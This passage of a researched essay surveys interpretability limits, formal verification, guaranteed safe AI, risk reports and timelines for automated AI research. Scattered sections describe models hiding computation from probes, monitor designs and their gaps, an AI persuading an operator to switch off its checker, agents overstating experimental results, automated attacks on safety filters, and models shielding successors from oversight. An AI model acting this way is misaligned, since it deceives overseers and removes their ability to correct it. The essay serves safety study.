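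Nanda argued that existing tools miss things and that there is no known correct answer to check their results against. Models seem to contain some clean mechanisms and also a long tail of special cases and partly learned patterns. A capable model might learn to arrange its computation so that a particular tool cannot read it. Proving that something is absent from a model is also very hard, and nobody knows whether understanding 90 percent of a model, or 99.99 percent, would be enough. Nanda tentatively defined high reliability as a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and would be shocked if probes achieved even 99 percent confidence on unfamiliar inputs in new generations of models.

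One reader suggested working around the gaps: if people understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the other 0.1 percent, along with any deception in it. Nanda answered that a label may not cover everything a part does. A feature labelled "cake" might have an activation of 2.37 on one token and 2.41 on another, and the difference could carry information that nobody has noticed. Parts that make sense individually might also do something unexpected together. But Nanda's main concern was whether anyone could understand 99.9 percent of a model. Another reader estimated that published explanations accounted for perhaps 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny parts of a model that researchers had tried to explain.

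Nanda still wanted interpretability as one safeguard among several, because tests of a model's behaviour also have serious gaps. If a safe model and a dangerous one give the same answers in every test, testers cannot use those answers to tell them apart, and an unreliable look inside is better than none. Nanda suggested running probes that need little compute on everything a model does. When a probe flags a problem, a check that needs more compute would follow, such as having a second model read the first one's written reasoning.

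How much the second model helps depends on which actions it checks. Suppose the probe catches 80 percent of dangerous actions, the second model catches 90 percent, and their failures are independent. If both check every action, together they catch 98 percent. If the second model checks only the actions the probe has flagged, they catch 72 percent, fewer than the second model would catch alone. Checking only flagged actions saves money and reduces false alarms, but the second model can't catch anything the probe misses.

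Nanda made one exception to this pessimism, for a future in which very large numbers of AI systems do interpretability research, and did not feel able to predict what they might discover.

### Explaining a storm by its molecules

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, thinks explaining a model part by part is the wrong goal. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott compared large models to the weather. Meteorologists do not forecast a storm by tracing every molecule, and psychologists do not explain a decision by adding up every neuron's contribution. People often can't explain their own decisions, such as choosing one parking space over the one next to it.

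The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubted that anyone could condense its behaviour into a kilobyte, which is about a paragraph of text and a billionth of a terabyte. A short explanation would leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

They also pointed to the field's record:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a model's decision. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values.
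- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one clear pattern, until researchers tried another collection of text and the pattern vanished.
- Researchers at DeepMind spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The group did worse when they changed the format of the task slightly.

Hendrycks prefers representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons, such as one for honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports this preference, since a single steering vector for "this is an evaluation" worked as well as features from sparse autoencoders. But like a probe, this method finds only what researchers think to look for. A model that has become more honest on average may also still lie in important cases.

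Potts (2025) replied to such sceptics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, arguing that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people built them and they are closed, deterministic systems. Biologists have a harder task and have not given up. Goodfire adds that researchers can repeat any experiment on any part of a model, and that fewer than 150 people were working on interpretability full time. Both replies are good reasons to expect progress, but easy experiments do not guarantee a short explanation. ARC's researchers had complete access to a network with 432 weights and still could not fully explain it.

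A kilobyte is too strict a standard, though. Nobody can keep a whole operating system in mind either, but engineers manage by reading the part they need. The difficulty is knowing which part to read when the danger is unfamiliar.

Supporters and critics also draw different lessons from an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users excessively. Potts noted that people had found the problem through the model's behaviour and fixed it without identifying any circuit. Potts was enthusiastic about the field but could not yet point to a success story for safety, and would rely on large-scale adversarial testing in the near term while investing in interpretability for when such tests stop working. Goodfire emphasised that OpenAI's expert testers had felt something was "off" before the release, and better tools might have let them find out what it was.

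Since then, the audits of Claude models have given supporters better examples, but those audits used tools that explain only part of a model.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Tests and audits examine a sample of what a model might do, while a proof can cover every case. In formal verification, someone states exactly what a program must or must not do, then proves mathematically that it complies. A small program called a proof checker examines every step. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that writing these proofs is an ideal job for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof, so a mistake does no damage and the model can try again.

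Until recently, formally verifying most software took too much work to be practical. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or 435 lines of code per person-year.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) shows how quickly this has changed. With Theorem, a formal methods company, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), which is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof.

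The proofs build on a set of fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. The proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes rather than a sample, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantee covers 239 starting points in the libraries. From each one, the program should finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

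One common memory error is reading beyond the end of a list. If a list has n items, numbered from 0, the program must never ask for an item i unless

0 ≤ i < n

A proof has to show that this is true every time the program reads the list, whatever the input. Some of the libraries did not meet their conditions at first, and Claude had to fix bugs before it could prove anything. Some of those bugs had gone unnoticed for years.

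The comparison with seL4 makes the new work look somewhat stronger than it is. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is much more than showing that it doesn't crash. A compression library that never crashes could still return the wrong file every time. But AI agents have begun to prove stronger properties. The programmer who writes as kirancodes describes a version of the compression library zlib that ten agents built and proved on their own.

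Nobody has to read the 180 million lines, because people only need to trust the checker and understand the statement it checked. The program doesn't have to be very readable either. Claude's proofs are about compiled code, the machine instructions that a processor runs, which few people could follow. The proofs are possible because programmers had mostly written the libraries to stay within their lists, so there was usually a reason for the property to hold, and Claude could find it.

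A language model's weights also define an exact program, so in principle someone could prove things about them directly. But training does not arrange the weights to make proofs short. Gross and colleagues found in their experiments that small, patternless errors made proofs hard to shorten even for a one-layer network. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to extract code first partly to avoid this problem. The new proofs make the checking step of their proposal much more plausible, but they don't help with extracting the code.

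A proof also covers only what it states. SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly, had a bug even though engineers had verified parts of it. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) explains which parts the proofs covered. Symbolic Software (2026) criticised the developers of a formally verified cryptographic library that gave users wrong results because of a fault in a lower layer that the library relied on.

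### Stating what must not happen

"Never reads beyond the end of a list" fits on one line of mathematics. Nobody knows how to write "does no harm" that way.

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Tegmark and Omohundro proposed an approach they called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI's actions meet the specification according to the model.

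Imagine an AI that controls the gate of a reservoir, whose water must never rise above 10 metres. Rain adds at most 0.5 metres an hour, and the fully open gate releases 0.8. Each hour, the AI proposes how much water to release, and a simple checker approves the proposal only if

current level + 0.5 − release ≤ 10

When the water is at 9.8 metres, the checker rejects a release of 0.1 because the water could reach 10.2. It approves a release of 0.4, which keeps the water at 9.9 or below. It always allows the gate to be opened fully, because that lowers the water by at least 0.3 metres. So if the water starts below the limit, it stays there however the AI works and whatever its goals are, and people only have to read the checker, not the AI.

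The guarantee has two weaknesses. The model of the world may be wrong, so the water can rise above the limit if a storm adds a full metre in an hour. The rule may also omit something important, so the AI could obey it and still flood a village downstream by releasing a lot of water at once. The engineers can add a rule for the village and another for the fish, but they cannot know when the list of rules is complete.

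Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a specification can be useful without covering everything people value, because it can rule out particular disasters. They do not claim that anyone can write a complete one, but they say people can choose cautious limits and use AI systems to help write and criticise the rules. Where certainty is impossible, the verifier can prove that the probability of a disaster is below some bound. For the reservoir, the engineers could plan for 0.7 metres of rain an hour and state how often they expect heavier rain.

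This is convincing for systems that affect the world in a few measurable ways, but much less so for an agent that writes emails. If the reservoir's AI could write to the operator, it might persuade the operator to switch off the checker, and ruling that out would require a mathematical model of how people respond to arguments. A company could forbid emails, but that would make the agent much less useful. So Yudkowsky's warning that a theorem about a program is a long way from a guarantee about the outside world still applies to general-purpose agents.

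### Readable programs that surprise their authors

Ordinary software gives some idea of how much readability helps when nobody has proved the code correct. Programmers write it in languages designed for people, add comments and review each other's changes, yet it still contains unintended faults. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to find 23,019 possible security flaws in 281 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726.

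A language model in the form of code would probably be much larger than any of these projects, and its developers would know it less well because no person would have designed it. Readers could easily overlook a dangerous mechanism that arose by accident, and they would be even less likely to find one that training had shaped to avoid detection.

But readable code makes a fault much easier to repair once somebody has found it. A programmer can usually see why the fault occurs, change a few lines and check what else depends on them. Repairs still require people, and by May 22, 2026, the projects had received 1,596 of the reports and acknowledged 1,451, but had added only 97 fixes to the software. So AI can make faults very easy to find while the work of understanding and correcting them piles up.

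### Why the risk was low in 2026

Developers of the most capable models cannot yet rely on any of the four kinds of control. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) nevertheless rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low for its models up to July 15. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does would very probably have been noticed. If such misalignment existed, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

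Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's outside judgement in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

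METR described the review as relatively lightweight because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

If METR is right, the main protection in mid-2026 was the models' limited capabilities, and that protection weakens with each more capable model. As models get better at acting covertly, their developers will depend more on detecting bad intentions and on restrictions that work regardless of a model's intentions.

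The models' ability to do AI research also matters, because it could bring more capable models sooner. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from automated research had been low in July. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

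## Whether there is enough time

If limited model capabilities were the main protection against catastrophe in 2026, interpretability has to improve before models become capable enough to cause one. In April 2025, Amodei described this in *The Urgency of Interpretability* as a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He also set Anthropic the goal of having interpretability "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

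### A goal for 2027

Amodei wanted a test like a brain scan, which would very probably show whether a model tended to lie, sought power or had weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct any problem and scan it again, although this brings back the risk that training teaches the model to pass the scan. An experiment at Anthropic had encouraged him. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

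His own estimates suggested that advanced AI might arrive before a reliable way to scan it. He would bet strongly on such a scan within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035, but he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which would be about 3 percent of the total if, as it believed possible even for a small model, there were a billion concepts to find. The 2027 goal of detecting most problems was less demanding than a full scan, because a tool that meets it could still miss a rare and serious problem.

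Anthropic lists dated safety goals in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* quotes the company calling these goals "ambitious but achievable" and accepting that failing to meet them would reflect poorly on it. In May 2026, Anthropic planned to include interpretability findings in its alignment assessments by October 1. On October 19, it reported that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, contained such findings. It then retired the alignment goal that included this plan and is considering which goals would be most effective.

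Anthropic's current public roadmap has dated goals for security, monitoring and policy but none for interpretability. The 2027 goal of reliably detecting most problems is missing, though Anthropic may have kept it internally, since it leaves some material out of the public version. Anthropic has reported using interpretability in its assessments, which is much less than reliably detecting most problems. Lindsey's team at Anthropic still does not consider white-box monitoring reliable enough to be the main defence.

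Amodei's date for very capable models has held up better. Anthropic thinks it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams in some fields, including AI.

### Time for four steps

A method may still need to be scaled up a great deal. Goodfire, for example, has applied parameter decomposition to a model with 67 million weights, while GPT-3, which is six years old, has 175 billion. Passing GPT-3 would take four tenfold increases. Whether there is time for them depends on when AI will match the best researchers, and forecasts of that date differ by more than a decade.

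Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier in the year, superintelligence had seemed at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

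Progress in mathematics was an important reason. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, because AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient or models smarter. They can use a method that works without a theory of it.

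*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is a recorded conversation between Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who wants a standard for readable reasoning. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about what happens if the supply of chips stays the same. Better AI could find more efficient ways to use those chips, which would produce still better AI, and so on. If this loop continued for long enough, ten years of progress might fit into six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance of happening in the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 percent.

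In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported strong progress towards the company's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this researcher as a system that could choose its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

Counting from December 2026, the dates leave this much time for each of the four steps:

| Whose date | What would happen | When | Time per step |
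|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | full automation of AI research | by the end of 2027 | 3 months |
| OpenAI | automated AI researcher | March 2028 | just under 4 months |
| Patel | AI equals the best AI researchers | about the end of 2028 | 6 months |
| Patel | AI equals the best experts in every field | by 2030 | 9 months |
| Erdil | full automation | 2040 | over 3 years |

In 2025, researchers were still testing parameter decomposition on toy networks, so moving to a small language model took about a year. If every further step also takes a year, the method will pass GPT-3's size at the end of 2030, too late for every date in the table except Erdil's. Relying on Erdil's median would be risky even for someone who accepts it, because Erdil also estimates up to a one-in-five chance of an explosion in AI progress within three years.

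Interpretability research can advance quickly. Amodei pointed out in 2025 that researchers had learned to find millions of concepts in a model, and to trace its reasoning, within a year. But a method can scale to large models and still fail at the task it is needed for. Researchers quickly applied sparse autoencoders to commercial models, but the method then did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests.

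Probes, the J-lens and descriptions of neurons already work on large models, so they could be in use by the earliest dates. But they are not yet reliable, and nobody knows how many steps it will take to make them so.

Any method also has to keep up with new models. If a company finishes a new model every three months and explaining one takes six, the explanation will always describe an outdated model.

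### Whether AI could do the research

AI might shorten the steps by doing the work. People would need the help anyway because there would be so many parts. Goodfire's decomposition had about 10,000, and one for a model the size of GPT-3 would have about 26 million if the number grew in proportion to the weights. AI agents can already describe neurons and write small networks, and there is some evidence that they can do safety research.

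*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes work at Anthropic in which AI agents acted as alignment researchers. The agents reduced all ten of the measurable failures they worked on in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

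Anthropic's roadmap contains a similar result. The company had paid outsiders to find ways past the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. It then built an automated system to attack the same filters and compared the two on eight questions and three generations of filter. The automated system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contest had taken weeks to months.

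In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It published broader figures in a November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that the agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at checking training runs but failed 75 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

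A success rate of 46 percent is useful when somebody checks each result, but not when the tasks build on each other. If a project needs five such tasks in a row, and each independently has a 46 percent chance of success, the project would succeed about 2 percent of the time. At 79 percent per task, it would succeed about 31 percent of the time. Tracing even a simple circuit by hand takes longer than these tasks.

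Agents have done worse when they needed a new idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

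AI models also have poor judgement about which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested models on 92 pairs of safety proposals. The best model picked the proposal that experts preferred 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by five points, so these results don't show that judgement is getting worse. But there is no sign that it improves along with the models' other abilities.

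In all the successes, the agents had a score that measured their progress. Parts of interpretability have one too, such as how much the prediction error rises when a model runs on only its labelled parts. But Heap and colleagues found that labels often score about as well on random networks as on trained ones, so agents told to raise that score could succeed without learning anything about what training produced. Noticing such a problem and inventing a better test takes the kind of judgement that models showed little of in TASTE. The exaggerated reports in Epoch's test are another reason to check what agents write about a network.

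AI agents will probably speed up the parts of each step that can be scored, while people still have to decide whether the results mean anything.

### Faster on both sides

The same agents also speed up the development of more capable models. Patel reports that METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

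AI companies call the eventual goal recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs the next generation of AI with little human help. Fortune reports that many safety experts fear this, while some people hope it would produce a breakthrough in safety. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, but adds that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue.

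Suppose interpretability needs four more years of research at today's pace, and dangerous capabilities need six. People would then have two years to use what they had learned. If AI made both kinds of research five times faster, interpretability would take just under 10 months and dangerous capabilities just over 14, leaving about five months.

AI may also speed up capabilities research more than interpretability research. A ten-week interpretability project might consist of eight weeks of experiments and two weeks of human judgement. If AI reduced the experiments to almost no time, the project would still take two weeks, which is five times faster. A capabilities project of the same length that needed only half a week of judgement would be 20 times faster. At those rates, dangerous capabilities would arrive in less than four months, well before the interpretability research was finished.

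Patel's argument about mathematics suggests that the difference could be real. A developer can adopt a training method that works without understanding why it works, but the purpose of interpretability is understanding. A company could compensate by assigning more of its agents to safety research, which requires a decision about priorities rather than a technical breakthrough.

Researchers outside the large companies may find it harder to keep up. Amodei recommended interpretability to academics partly because much of it needs little computing power. But Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers now use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, more than Mehta and colleagues spent on their whole project.

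### What a tax costs in time

Even if a readable form arrives in time, developers have to choose it. A company that accepts an interpretability tax gets less ability for its money than a competitor that does not, and one can roughly convert this loss into time. By the estimate Li cites, general ability per weight doubles every three and a half months. If running costs are proportional to the number of weights, a model that costs twice as much to run is about three and a half months behind:

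| Running cost compared with an ordinary model | Time behind |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.5 months |
| 10 times | 12 months |
| 100 times | 23 months |
| 1,000 times | 35 months |

These figures are rough, because the estimate comes from common tests and may not hold for the largest models. But if they are about right, a company with a one-year lead could use a readable form that needs ten times the computation and still stay level with its nearest competitor. Weight-sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times the computation, which would use up a lead of two or three years. A developer with no lead would need a readable form that takes almost no extra computation, a law that also binds its competitors, or an agreement to slow down.

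The least expensive options, such as probes and neuron descriptions, leave the matrices in place. Some customers might also pay for readability. Amodei gave the example of mortgage decisions, which the law requires lenders to explain, and wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage. But an explanation of why a bank refused a loan is much narrower than evidence that an agent has no hidden aims, so customers may not pay for the research that matters most for control.

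In 2025, Amodei thought it was too early for a law requiring companies to examine the inner workings of their models, since nobody knew what such a law should specify. He wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover. But even with access to a model's file, inspectors still need tools to understand it.

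### OpenAI and Goodfire

OpenAI's dealings with Goodfire, an interpretability startup in which Anthropic has invested, show that a leading developer will pay for interpretability when it does not have to change its models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were struggling to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire about either an acquisition or a partnership. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that Goodfire declined to be bought because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise.

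On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four organisations whose staff would work with the company's internal systems. Goodfire's researchers will analyse the inside of OpenAI's models to monitor training runs, find faults and improve alignment. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which makes it weaker as an independent check but no less useful for finding problems.

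The other three organisations have more of an auditing role. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. This also matters for automated safety research, because a model protecting its successor could leave the dangerous part out of an explanation.

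Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers who think OpenAI's programme falls far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said the evaluators have very narrow access. She said only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

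### Buying time

Amodei proposed restricting exports of advanced chips to China to gain time. With a lead of one or two years, democratic countries could spend part of it on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. Without a lead, he expected competition to make any slowdown essentially impossible. The United States has since tightened its controls. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

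A two-year delay would move OpenAI's target from March 2028 to March 2030. Parameter decomposition would then have just under 10 months for each of its four steps, which is still slightly too little if each step takes a year. If agents could shorten each step to six months, the method would be ready more than a year early.

Others think competition with China makes a slowdown harder to arrange. Patel writes that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on the need to stop antagonising China if a safe transition to superintelligence requires a global treaty. But Kokotajlo expects people to lose control of AI within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

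Paul Christiano of ARC wants to pause progress on the algorithms behind frontier AI until security and alignment are ready. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Christiano's estimate that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government has a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year. None of the methods that still need several steps of scaling would be ready by then.

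Anthropic now also thinks that governments may need to target the pace of AI development directly, because automated research could make progress too fast for safety measures to keep up. It has promised that by January 15, 2027, it will publish either a proposal for doing so or its reasons for not making one.
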